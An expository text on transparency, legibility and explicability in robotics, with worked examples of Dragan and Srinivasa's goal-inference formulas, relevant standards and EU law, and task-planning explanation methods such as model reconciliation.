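In machine learning, transparency is a property of the model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Rosenfeld and Richardson report that researchers informally treat transparency as the opposite of being a black box. A small decision tree is transparent because a person can directly follow the short series of questions that leads to its answer, while a deep neural network is not, because people need a separate tool to make sense of it. Such a tool may help explain the network's decisions, but in Rosenfeld and Richardson's scheme this makes the system more interpretable, not transparent.

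Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides this sense into three, each of which calls for its own test:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A tester could hand people the model and an input and see whether they arrive at the right output.
- It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that people can grasp. A tester could point to one part and ask what it does.
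- It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the method that trained it, for example well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution. This is a question for a mathematician rather than a user.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a formula that adds up thousands of weighted sensor readings may be decomposable, because each weight shows how much one reading counts, but nobody could work through it in their head.

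Transparency in this sense can make the other kinds easier to achieve. If engineers write a robot's plan as a set of named behaviours, a display can show those behaviours by name. A robot arm that runs on one large neural network has no such set, so its designers would have to build a second system to describe what the network is doing, then check that the description is right. But a transparent model doesn't by itself help the person across the table. Even if the arm chooses between the bottles by three simple rules, a person who can't see the rules still has to wait and watch the hand.

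### A transparent system with an opaque middle

Black and Salcudean study a system that shows how far apart these meanings are. It is designed to let a remote expert guide ultrasound examinations in places that have no specialist. The expert moves a controller shaped like an ultrasound probe, and a novice beside the patient in effect takes the place of the remote robot. The novice wears a mixed-reality headset that shows a virtual probe copying the expert's movements, and keeps the real probe lined up with it. Sensors on the real probe measure the contact force, and the controller reproduces that force in the expert's hand.

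The mathematics of remote control still applies. Perfect transparency would require the novice to follow the virtual probe instantly and exactly. In tests, novices trailed it by 200 to 350 milliseconds but settled to within 3 mm of it. In the mathematical model, if there is no communication delay, the two sides match in force and motion once the novice has caught up, and the system is transparent. An expert holding the probe still against a patient's abdomen could then feel the patient and not the novice.

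Yet the part in the middle is a human novice. No display exposes the novice's decision making, and nobody can inspect it as Wortham and colleagues inspected their robot's software. Black and Salcudean don't make this comparison, but their analysis shows why the two kinds of transparency are independent. They model the novice as a mass attached to the virtual probe by a spring and a damper. This model is enough to calculate what the expert will feel, but it includes nothing about what the novice believes or intends. The system could still count as transparent by Kim and Hinds's definition, because the expert and the novice can talk and the novice can explain their own actions.

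The two aims can also conflict. To cope with long communication delays, Black and Salcudean consider letting the expert feel a local computer model of the patient instead of the forces sent back from the novice. If the model underestimates the tissue's stiffness, the expert pushes in too far and the novice has to press harder than the expert can feel. A more lifelike simulation gives the expert less reason to suspect a problem. A level 3 display, as Chen and colleagues define it, could warn that the stiffness estimate is uncertain, but the warning would draw the expert's attention back to the machinery.

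### Do standards and laws settle the matter?

The main standards and laws that apply to robots give "transparency" several meanings and tests, for different people, so they don't settle the disagreement over the term.

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to making transparency measurable. It describes levels of transparency, from 0 (none) up to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification bodies, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot can therefore have a high level for users and a low one for investigators, so a statement that it is "transparent to level 3" is incomplete unless it names the group.

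Many of the levels are easy to check. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in some other situation. An assessor can ask the robot these questions and note whether it answers. But the levels mostly concern what the system or its maker provides, so a robot could reach level 3 with explanations that its users misunderstand. The 59% ceiling in the Wortham experiments suggests that this is a practical concern. The assessor would need to add a comprehension test to detect it.

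Two international documents from 2025 cover AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent to its various stakeholders. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes objectives and methods for explainability and interpretability. An assessor can use the taxonomy to check a manufacturer's documentation for gaps. Neither document sets a minimum score for a robot's users on a test of understanding.

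The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, uses "transparency" in more than one way. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are people or organisations that use the system professionally, so the article is not written for bystanders or people who use a robot privately at home.

*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* quotes Article 13 as saying that providers and users should be able to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". That wording isn't in the adopted article, and the difference would change an assessment. Under the quoted wording, an assessor would ask people how the system works. The adopted text is more about how people use the system's output. An assessor could check whether the instructions for use describe the system's capabilities, limitations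 and accuracy, as the article requires, and then give deployers a mixture of good and bad outputs and count how often they respond appropriately. This would be close to the test Mercado and colleagues ran, though the Act doesn't prescribe it.

Article 50 of the same Act, which also has "transparency" in its title, includes a duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An assessor only has to check for the notice, and a robot could meet this duty without indicating where it is going.

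The dates when Article 13 starts to apply are less settled than its wording. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so assessments should follow the amended timetable rather than the 2024 text.

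The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots, though its relevant passage does not use the word "transparency". One of its ergonomic requirements covers machinery whose behaviour or logic is wholly or partly "self-evolving" and which works with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". The regulation also mentions words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement as ways for a machine to respond to people.

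This one duty covers both what the machine is about to do and why, which researchers usually study separately. An assessor could stop the machine mid-task, ask operators what it was about to do, record how early they could tell, and then ask them why. The regulation sets no threshold for either answer. Because the duty concerns communication with operators, the assessor would not have to question a visitor standing in the machine's path.

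## How was legibility turned into something that can be computed?

An assessor can measure something close to legibility by stopping a machine mid-task and recording how early people can tell what it is about to do. This kind of test isn't enough for a robot that plans its own movements, because the robot has to estimate beforehand what a person would infer from each path it might take. Dragan and colleagues published a formula for this in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa extended the work in a 2014 journal article. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses the 2013 formula unchanged.

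### Legible because predictable

Roboticists already used the word "legible", but many assumed that people can read a robot's intentions whenever it moves as they expect. *Towards Legible Robot Navigation* (Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, 2013) reviewed 18 articles on making robot behaviour legible, which recommended that robots move as people do, repeat the same stereotyped movements, take efficient routes, stay in view, respect social conventions and add gestures such as glancing or pointing. Apart from the gestures, these measures make a robot familiar, considerate or easy to see, and only indirectly show what it intends. For example, *Legible robot navigation in the proximity of moving humans* (Kruse, Basili and colleagues, 2012) reported that a simulated robot moved more like a human, and argued that comparing robot and human movement helps in assessing and improving legibility.

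Lichtenthäler and Kirsch define a robot's behaviour as legible if a person can infer its next actions, goals and intentions, and if the behaviour also fulfils the person's expectations. In their study, participants watched simulated videos in which a person crossed a robot's path in an office. Participants predicted where the robot was heading, and rated how well its behaviour matched their expectations and how surprising it was. If a robot swung wide to reveal its destination, participants could predict the destination correctly but still rate the behaviour as unexpected and surprising.

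They mainly recommended that a robot drive as straight as possible towards its goal. They knew this conflicted with Dragan and colleagues' finding that a sweeping arm movement shows the goal better, and suggested that an arm moving with nobody in its way may differ from a robot whose path a person might cross. They may be right, but the two groups had also defined legibility differently, so they would have disagreed somewhat even if they had studied the same robot. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch later divided legibility into *goal-predictability* and *trajectory-predictability*, which are close to what Dragan and colleagues call legibility and predictability, respectively.

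### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan and colleagues took their distinction from the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, who describe two ways people connect actions with goals. In an *action-to-goal* inference, someone who sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder can infer that he wants coffee. In a *goal-to-action* inference, someone who already knows that the man wants coffee can expect him to pour beans into the grinder.

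Legible motion supports action-to-goal inference, and predictable motion supports goal-to-action inference.

Both inferences rest on the *principle of rational action*, the idea that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. Even infants show surprise when somebody takes a needlessly roundabout route, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that the principle extends to robots. If people expect efficiency, a robot can use how inefficient a path would be for each goal to estimate how surprising the path will be and which goals it makes more likely.

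### From cost to predictability

The formulas describe efficiency with a *cost function*, C, which assigns a single number to a whole path, ξ (the Greek letter xi). The number is lower for more efficient paths. C represents what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, which may differ from what the robot's software minimises. If people expect an arm to take the shortest route, C can be the length of the path.

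The most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost. But an observer would hardly be astonished by a path that was very slightly longer, so the model also needs a probability for less efficient paths. In her doctoral thesis, Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives one by supposing that the observer expects a certain average cost. Many probability distributions have that average. She chooses the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond the average itself. The probability of a path then falls exponentially as its cost rises, which gives the predictability score:

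Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here exp(−C) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −C. Each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

The score lies between 0 and 1. A long, straight reach scores lower than a short, straight one, even if the observer expected exactly those paths, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a path will surprise anyone. The score is useful for comparing paths with the same start and goal, but comparing scores across different tasks is misleading.

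### From cost to the probability of a goal

For legibility, the robot has to estimate what an observer believes partway through a movement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(G | ξ(S→Q)) ∝ P(ξ(S→Q) | G) × P(G)

S is the robot's starting position, Q is its current position and ξ(S→Q) is the part of the path the observer has seen. G is one of the possible goals. P(G) is the *prior*, how likely that goal seemed before the robot moved. P(ξ(S→Q) | G) is the probability that a robot heading for G would begin with that path. ∝ means "is proportional to".

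To find that term, the model considers every path from S to G, weights each by its probability and asks what share of the total begins with the movement seen so far. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each sum with a value based on the cheapest path. This shortcut suits costs that are quadratic, or nearly so, and is rougher for others. The result is

P(G | ξ(S→Q)) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)] − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G)) × P(G)

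V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the current position to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost from the start. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. For each goal, the formula compares the lowest total cost still possible, given the robot's path so far, with the lowest cost possible from the start. If the path so far would be a long detour on the way to a goal, the robot is probably heading for a different one.

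### Two ways to the right-hand bottle

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one bottle at (−1, 4) and another at (1, 4). The robot's goal is the right-hand bottle, the observer initially considers both bottles equally likely to be the goal, and C is the length of the path. Each bottle is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12 units from the start.

The straight path to the right-hand bottle reaches its halfway point at (0.5, 2). A detour first runs straight to (2, 0.5), then turns towards the bottle. The table gives the goal probability at these two points, where the hand has travelled equally far.

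| Step | Straight path, at (0.5, 2) | Detour, at (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Shortest way on to the right bottle | 2.06 | 3.64 |
| Shortest way on to the left bottle | 2.50 | 4.61 |
| Extra length if the goal is the right bottle | 2.06 + 2.06 − 4.12 = 0 | 2.06 + 3.64 − 4.12 = 1.58 |
| Extra length if the goal is the left bottle | 2.06 + 2.50 − 4.12 = 0.44 | 2.06 + 4.61 − 4.12 = 2.55 |
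| Weight of the right bottle | exp(0) = 1 | exp(−1.58) = 0.206 |
| Weight of the left bottle | exp(−0.44) = 0.645 | exp(−2.55) = 0.078 |
| Probability of the right bottle | 1 ÷ 1.645 = 0.61 | 0.206 ÷ 0.284 = 0.73 |

After the same distance, the observer in the model is more confident that the right-hand bottle is the goal if the path is the detour rather than the straight one, because the detour is a poor way to reach either bottle but a much worse way to reach the left one. But the whole detour is 5.70 units long, 38% longer than the straight path, and its predictability score is about a fifth as high.

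The benefit depends on how ambiguous the scene is. If the bottles stood 1 unit apart instead of 2, the probability halfway along the straight path would be only 0.53, barely above chance. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their planner exaggerated more when the possible goals were closer together.

The probabilities also depend on the scale of C. Measuring the same table in units half as long would double every distance and change the two probabilities to 0.71 and 0.87. The movement would be the same, but the model would assume an observer who is stricter about efficiency. Dragan's derivation contains a scale factor for this strictness, which she absorbs into C. Two studies that both use path length can therefore get different probabilities for the same movement if their scales differ.

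### A score for the whole movement

A goal probability describes one moment, and a legible movement should make the goal clear early. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement and gives more weight to the beginning:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ(S→ξ(t))) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

In this formula, ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t and f(t) is the weight. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily from T at the start to 0 at the end. The integrals add up the values over time, and dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

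If the hand moves at constant speed, the straight path to the right-hand bottle scores about 0.58 and the detour about 0.67. Neither path can score close to 1, because even when the hand reaches the right-hand bottle, the model gives that bottle a probability of only 0.88. The hand could still turn round and reach the other bottle for just 2 more units. People at the table would have no doubt by then, so the score is better for ranking paths than for predicting how sure people will be.

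A robot can also use the score to plan. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly shifts it in whatever direction raises legibility. In a scene like the one with the bottles, the path gradually bulges away from the other object. The robot exaggerates its movement, as animators have long done to make a character's intentions clear, though nobody programmed it to. Dragan reports similar behaviour in a robot's grip, which opens wider than necessary on the way to the larger of two objects.

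The same calculation shows when exaggeration is useless. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since a bend to either side would suggest the object on that side. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) defines predictable motion as the most probable motion given the goal, and legible motion as the motion that makes the goal most probable. The two coincide when efficient motion towards the true goal would be very unlikely for any other goal. For example, a robot in a corridor that might be heading for either end rules out one end by driving efficiently towards the other.

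### Do viewers agree with the scores?

The first experiment tested whether viewers would rank two paths in opposite orders for predictability and legibility, as the formulas do. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. They filmed a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. For each character, they designed one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score.

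The researchers tried to keep other clues out of the videos. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same on both paths, and the human's head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow the person's eyes. One set of participants rated how well the paths matched their expectations, and another did the video-stopping test for legibility. In that test, a wrong guess scored 0 and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

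Someone who stopped the video at a random moment and guessed would average 2.5 on this scale, so viewers scored well above chance with both the legible paths (6.75) and the predictable ones (5.73). This scoring treats a wrong guess as if the viewer would never have corrected it, so Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated the probability of a correct answer at each moment, which was higher for the legible paths throughout.

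Participants rated the predictable paths 0.8 of a point higher on the seven-point scale for matching their expectations. The article reports the same small effect size as for legibility (η² = .02), but its other statistics imply that the effect explains closer to 6% of the variance, which is still modest.

One likely reason is that the paths differed little. HERB's legible path had a calculated legibility of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for its predictable path. Dragan and Srinivasa mainly blame the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer, and the ratings of HERB support this explanation.

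### Five people, five expected movements

The predictable path matched expectations better for the dot and, according to the article, for the human. (The printed p-value for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant, but this is probably a typo for 0.028.) For HERB, the supposedly less predictable path matched expectations at least as well.

The drawings participants made before watching help explain this. For the dot and the human, people mostly drew a straight line. For HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew something close to the legible curve. The cost function was based on the assumption that everybody would expect a direct reach.

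Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would move, and why. All five described different movements or gave different reasons:

- One expected the hand to come in from the right because it was big and might knock over the other object.
- Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
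- A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, tracing two straight segments.
- A fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- The last thought it would push against the other object for support.

Their answers make sense because HERB was unfamiliar to them. They had to guess what its joints and fingers allowed, whereas most people have watched thousands of human reaches and have a good idea of what an arm can do. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the assumed cost function than against the idea that people judge a movement by what they expect.

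Expectations may also change quickly. In a second follow-up, Dragan first showed 16 people HERB making a predictable movement in a different situation, then asked which of the two original paths better matched their expectations. About 70% chose the predictable path. She reports this as significant (p = .0251), but if each person made a single choice, 11 or more of the 16 would choose that path by chance about one time in ten. By itself, the result is promising but weak evidence that a little experience helps.

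People tended to identify HERB's goal earlier from the legible curve, even though HERB's predictable path did not match expectations. The advantage looked smaller for the human character, whose viewers were usually right but waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a small oddity makes them hesitate. This is a conjecture, because the statistical analysis found no significant difference between the characters.

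### Why the limit on cost is necessary

If exaggerating a motion slightly raises its legibility score, a planner that maximises the score may keep exaggerating. Dragan and Srinivasa proved in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) that in some scenes this can make the path arbitrarily unpredictable.

In the bottle example, the cost of the movement so far, C[ξ(S→Q)], counts equally against both bottles in the goal formula, so it cancels out of the comparison. The observer in the model therefore considers only where the hand is now and how much further it has to go to each bottle. However bizarre the route has been, the probabilities assigned to the two bottles still add up to one.

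Dragan and Srinivasa's planner defines cost as half the squared speed, added up over time. With one unit of time left, the lowest-cost path to a bottle has a cost of half the squared distance to it. If the hand is x units to the right of the centre line, the cost of reaching the left bottle exceeds the cost of reaching the right one by 2x. The probability that the hand is heading for the right bottle is 0.88 when the hand is level with that bottle, at x = 1. It rises to 0.98 at x = 2 and 0.998 at x = 3, where the hand is well past the bottle. Moving further out always raises the probability a little more, so maximising it sets no limit on how far out the hand should go.

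A person watching such a movement would probably conclude that the arm was broken or wanted something else. *Generating Legible Motion* addresses this with a limit on the cost:

C[ξ] ≤ β

The limit β (beta) is the highest cost a path may have. Below the limit, the planner can exaggerate freely. At the limit, it can still reshape the path to make it more legible, but it can't raise the cost any further. Dragan and Srinivasa call the permitted paths a *trust region* because they trust the model of the observer for those paths. In the bottle example, where cost is path length, a limit of 5 would allow a curve up to 21% longer than the straight path but rule out the detour to (2, 0.5).

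The limit keeps the planner away from cases that the model handles badly but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it doesn't correct the model. Planners that choose whole sequences of actions have the same trade-off, and according to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, they too can increase legibility without bound if plan cost is allowed to keep rising.

### How much exaggeration helped

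The second experiment tested the limit with a dot that moved towards one of two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa generated paths for β = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and added the most predictable path, which they labelled 0. They recruited 320 people and kept 297 after excluding those who gave incomplete answers or failed an attention check. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they recognised the goal.

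The choice of limit had a much larger effect on legibility than the choice of path in the first experiment. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility peaked at a limit of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that legibility would then fall, but the drop after 40 was not significant.

The distribution of the answers suggested why. With very large limits, most people stopped the video near the beginning, when the dot swung sharply to one side, while others waited until it had almost reached the goal. Few answered in between. Because people chose when to answer, the measure couldn't show whether they would have been confused in the middle of the video.

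Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 new participants the first half of a dot's path and asked which goal it was heading for, how confident they were from 1 to 7, and how strongly they believed it was heading for neither goal. They compared the predictable path with those for limits of 40 and 320. Confidence, which they adjusted to count confident wrong answers as negative, was highest at 40. They report that it was significantly higher than at 320, although the printed p-value, 0.45, doesn't match the other figures and is probably a misprint for .045. Participants believed more strongly at 320 that the dot was heading for neither goal, and this difference was much clearer (p < .001).

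This is good evidence that people consider a possibility that the model leaves out. The evidence that extreme exaggeration makes the goal harder to recognise is weaker, because it comes from the smaller follow-up and from one point midway through the movement. Designers also can't just copy the value 40, because it is specific to one scene, one simple character and one scale of cost. Dragan and Srinivasa list the choice of β for a new situation among the unsolved problems.

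### What the formula leaves to the researcher

Under the definition, an observer infers the goal from the movement, and movements that make the goal clear early are more legible. To calculate a score, the researcher still has to make several decisions about the observer.

The formula assigns probability only to the goals that the researcher includes. Even with just two bottles to reach for, an observer might think that the arm is about to wipe the table or point at something. The relevant goals also depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on and may not care where it is going. A movement can be highly legible about the robot's destination and still leave the pedestrian unsure which way to step. The researcher must also choose the prior carefully, because a person who believes that the robot can't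 lift a full bottle won't consider both bottles equally likely.

The cost function is harder to choose, as the answers about HERB show. Researchers could try to learn it from people who demonstrate the movements they expect, or let people become familiar with the robot until they expect its actual movements. Dragan and Srinivasa found both approaches promising but limited, particularly for complicated arms. An observer may also expect the robot to keep clear of obstacles such as a wall, but a planner that maximises legibility may push the path closer to the wall to show which object the robot is aiming for. Even with the right cost function, calculating the lowest-cost remaining path can be slow for an arm with many joints in a cluttered space. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* treats the goal probability as impractical to obtain directly, so it uses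 a substitute.

The original calculations also assume that the observer sees everything, which Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa call the assumption of an "omniscient observer" in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*. Someone facing the two bottles would easily see the hand swing to the right, but someone at the side of the table, looking along the line of that swing, might notice little more than the hand coming closer or moving away. The movement has the same score for both because the formula doesn't include viewpoint. With several people in the room, the planner also has to decide whose view matters, a problem that *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses using the 2013 model of the observer.

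Finally, Goyal and colleagues note that earlier work on legible motion assumed an attentive observer, although people in public places are often texting or talking. They represent inattention by dividing the cost by a number, λ. A larger λ makes differences in efficiency count for less, and a completely distracted observer considers all the goals equally likely. In the bottle example, λ = 2 would lower the probability after the first leg of the detour from 0.73 to 0.62. This describes a person who watches the whole movement but takes in less of it, but not someone who looks up from a phone halfway through and has missed the opening, which the usual legibility score weights most heavily.

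## When does a robot behave as expected, and when must it explain itself?

Besides planning the path of each reach, a household robot clearing a table must choose which things to carry first, whether to open the dishwasher before picking up a plate, and which way to drive. Roboticists call making these choices *task planning*. A planning program starts with the current state of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions. The list includes what each action requires, what it changes and a measure of what it uses, such as time or energy. The program then searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total.

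A person may find a robot's plan odd, even if every movement looks normal, because, for example, they don't know that a dishwasher is shut or they think the robot can do something it can't. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) bases its taxonomy on this kind of mismatch, comparing the robot's planning problem with the observer's version of it. The two may differ in their available actions, current state or goal. The taxonomy also accounts for what the observer can see and how well they can plan, because people who can't work out the best plan won't expect it.

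### Three pictures of a grid

The taxonomy defines three qualities:

- *Explicability* is how close a plan is to what the observer expects, when the observer knows the goal.
- *Predictability* is how far the robot's actions narrow down the ways the plan could continue, again when the observer knows the goal.
- *Legibility* is how far those actions narrow down the goals the robot might have.

All three are matters of degree. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate them with a robot that moves from cell to cell on a grid and can't go backwards.

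In the picture illustrating legibility, the observer thinks the robot could be heading for any of three cells. One route keeps all three likely for the first few steps, while the legible route reveals the right cell with its first move.

In the picture for explicability, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight to it. A detour is the better plan for the robot because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. But an observer who hasn't thought about the arm sees only a needlessly long route, so the detour is inexplicable.

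A plan can be explicable but unpredictable. Suppose an observer knows that the robot's goal is two cells to the right and one cell up. The robot can go up-right-right, right-up-right or right-right-up. These routes are equally short, so an observer who expects a shortest route would find any of them explicable. If the robot goes up first, only one shortest route remains. But if it starts by going right, two remain, and the observer has to guess when it will turn.

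A predictable plan can also be inexplicable. Once the robot with the protruding arm starts its detour, it can't turn back, so it may have only one way left to reach the goal. The observer can then predict exactly where it will go next, but still wouldn't have expected the detour. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) studies *t-predictability*, which depends only on how well people can guess the rest of a plan from its first *t* actions, so a plan can be t-predictable even if those first actions are strange.

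What observers can judge also depends on when they are asked. Before the robot moves, they can only predict a plan they already expect, so a predictable plan must also be explicable. After the last action, nothing is left to predict, but observers can still judge whether the whole plan made sense. If an experimenter shows people a finished plan and asks how predictable it was, the experimenter is probably measuring something closer to explicability.

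### One quality, several names

In *transparent planning*, a robot picks actions that convey its goal to an observer quickly. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this is the same as legibility, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* also treats the two as equivalent. A transparent plan in this sense needs no display and exposes none of the robot's software.

"Plan legibility" has had two meanings. In a 2019 paper, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati used it for plans that leave an observer with several similar possibilities. The observer knows the goal, so the taxonomy lists the paper under predictability. But the taxonomy also uses "plan legibility" in its own definition of legibility, where the uncertainty is about goals.

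The taxonomy's treatment of predictability is also questionable. It lists the 2013 motion paper by Dragan and colleagues under predictability, but their formula scores a path's cost and doesn't count the ways it could continue. On the grid, the formula would give all three shortest routes the same score, so it is closer to the taxonomy's explicability. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) adds to the confusion by describing the *legibility* of Dragan and colleagues as "analogous to predictability in ours".

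Zhang and colleagues also devised an early measure of explicability. They assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks, and calculated

Explicability = number of actions a person can assign to a task ÷ total number of actions

In their example, a rover has to put a box in a storage area and observe two places. It drives to a box and loads it, and a person labels both actions "collect". The person now expects the rover to store the box and is surprised when it drives somewhere else, but can still label this action "observe". The rover then drives straight back, which fits no task. Three of the four actions have a label, so the score so far is 0.75, but the person expected only two of the four.

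Chakraborti and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier paper, criticise the measure because people may be able to label an action without having expected it. In an example from the 2015 paper, a robot that has to darken a room could break the light bulbs. Anyone could label that action "darken the room", but few people would expect it.

They also suspect that participants in such studies may report what they want the robot to do rather than what they expect it to do. Someone who objects to a robot vacuuming at night might not want the noise, or might not expect a designer to have allowed it, and it is hard to tell these reasons apart with a labelling task.

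### A revealing route that people misread

The taxonomy treats legibility and explicability as separate, so a plan could have either without the other. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this holds when people are unsure that they know all the robot's possible goals. In its example, an office robot may be fetching coffee or mail. The robot can't move backwards, so if it moves far enough to the right, it can no longer reach the mail. A formula that considers only these two goals then gives coffee a probability of 1, however strange the route.

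Their solution is to add an "unknown" hypothesis, which covers the chance that the robot is doing something the observer hasn't thought of or has malfunctioned. They represent it as a robot that acts at random. The measures then become, apart from scaling,

Explicability = 1 − P(unknown | actions so far)

Legibility = P(true goal | actions so far)

Suppose the observer initially assigns probabilities of 49.5% each to coffee and mail, and 1% to "unknown". The robot then takes a route that rules out mail and that a random robot would be 500 times as likely to take as one fetching coffee. The weights are 0.495 × 1 for coffee and 0.01 × 500 = 5 for "unknown", so the probability of coffee falls to 0.495 ÷ 5.495, or 9%. By these definitions, legibility can never exceed explicability, because the true goal's probability is part of what remains after subtracting the probability of "unknown", so an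 inexplicable plan is also illegible.

In the experiment, 27 of the 30 people who saw the swinging route said that the robot wanted neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw a more direct route, 28 correctly chose coffee. The instructions had mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the maps included a plant and a bin, so the result shows how people interpret a route when they have a reason to consider other goals, as they often would in a real office. It also fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that extreme exaggeration led viewers to suspect a dot was heading for neither goal.

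### The fewest facts that make a plan look right

When a robot's best plan looks wrong to an observer, the robot can either switch to the plan the observer expects or keep its own plan and correct the observer's model of the situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls the second option *model reconciliation*. An explanation is complete when its corrections make the robot's plan the best one in the observer's model too.

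Suppose the robot with the protruding arm has to drive from a shelf to a table, and can take three routes:

| Route | Seconds, according to the person | Seconds, for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 4 | 14, because it has to edge its arm past the wall |
| Corridor | 6 | 10, because a carpet slows its wheels |
| Long way round | 8 | 8 |

The person expects the robot to use the gap, but it goes the long way round. If it explains only that its arm would slow it down in the gap, the person will wonder why it didn't take the corridor, so it must mention the carpet as well. With both facts, the person can see that the long way round is fastest. The robot needn't add that its battery is half full or that somebody has moved a chair in another room, since neither affects which route is fastest.

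Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest set of facts that achieves this a *minimally complete explanation*. To find it, their program starts from the person's model, changes facts one at a time to match the robot's, and checks whether the robot's plan is now the best. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three facts were enough. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences but nearly two hours with ten.

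A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns something new. Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. To someone who knows none of this, tucking looks like a wasted step, and the robot can justify it by saying that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has left out a step. A *monotonic* explanation avoids this by including every fact needed to keep the plan looking right whatever else the person learns. For Fetch, the shortest such explanation says that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

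Several explanations may be equally short. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. So the number of facts in an explanation is at best a rough guide to its quality.

### A costlier plan or a longer explanation?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the robot weigh the two approaches while it plans. It chooses the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

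|E| + α × (C − C*)

where |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, C is the cost of the plan to the robot and C* is the cost of its cheapest plan. The number α sets how heavily extra cost counts compared with an extra fact. Whatever the robot chooses must look like the best plan to the person once they have heard the explanation.

For the robot with the protruding arm, the options are:

| Route | Facts to explain | Extra seconds | Total |
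|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | None | 6 | 6α |
| Corridor | The arm | 2 | 1 + 2α |
| Long way round | The arm and the carpet | 0 | 2 |

If α is below 0.25, the robot edges through the gap and says nothing. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it tells the person about its arm and takes the corridor, which the person now thinks is the fastest route. Above 0.5, it goes the long way round and explains both facts. A low α would suit a robot with a poor radio link, because each message is hard to send.

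The formula covers only the robot's side and leaves out the effort a person spends understanding an explanation or checking a plan, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

In a demonstration of the method, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander whose map is outdated. The robot can clear some rubble and explain one change to the map, or go through a collapsed wall and explain three changes. The route the commander expects is blocked, so even the plan closest to it needs some explanation.

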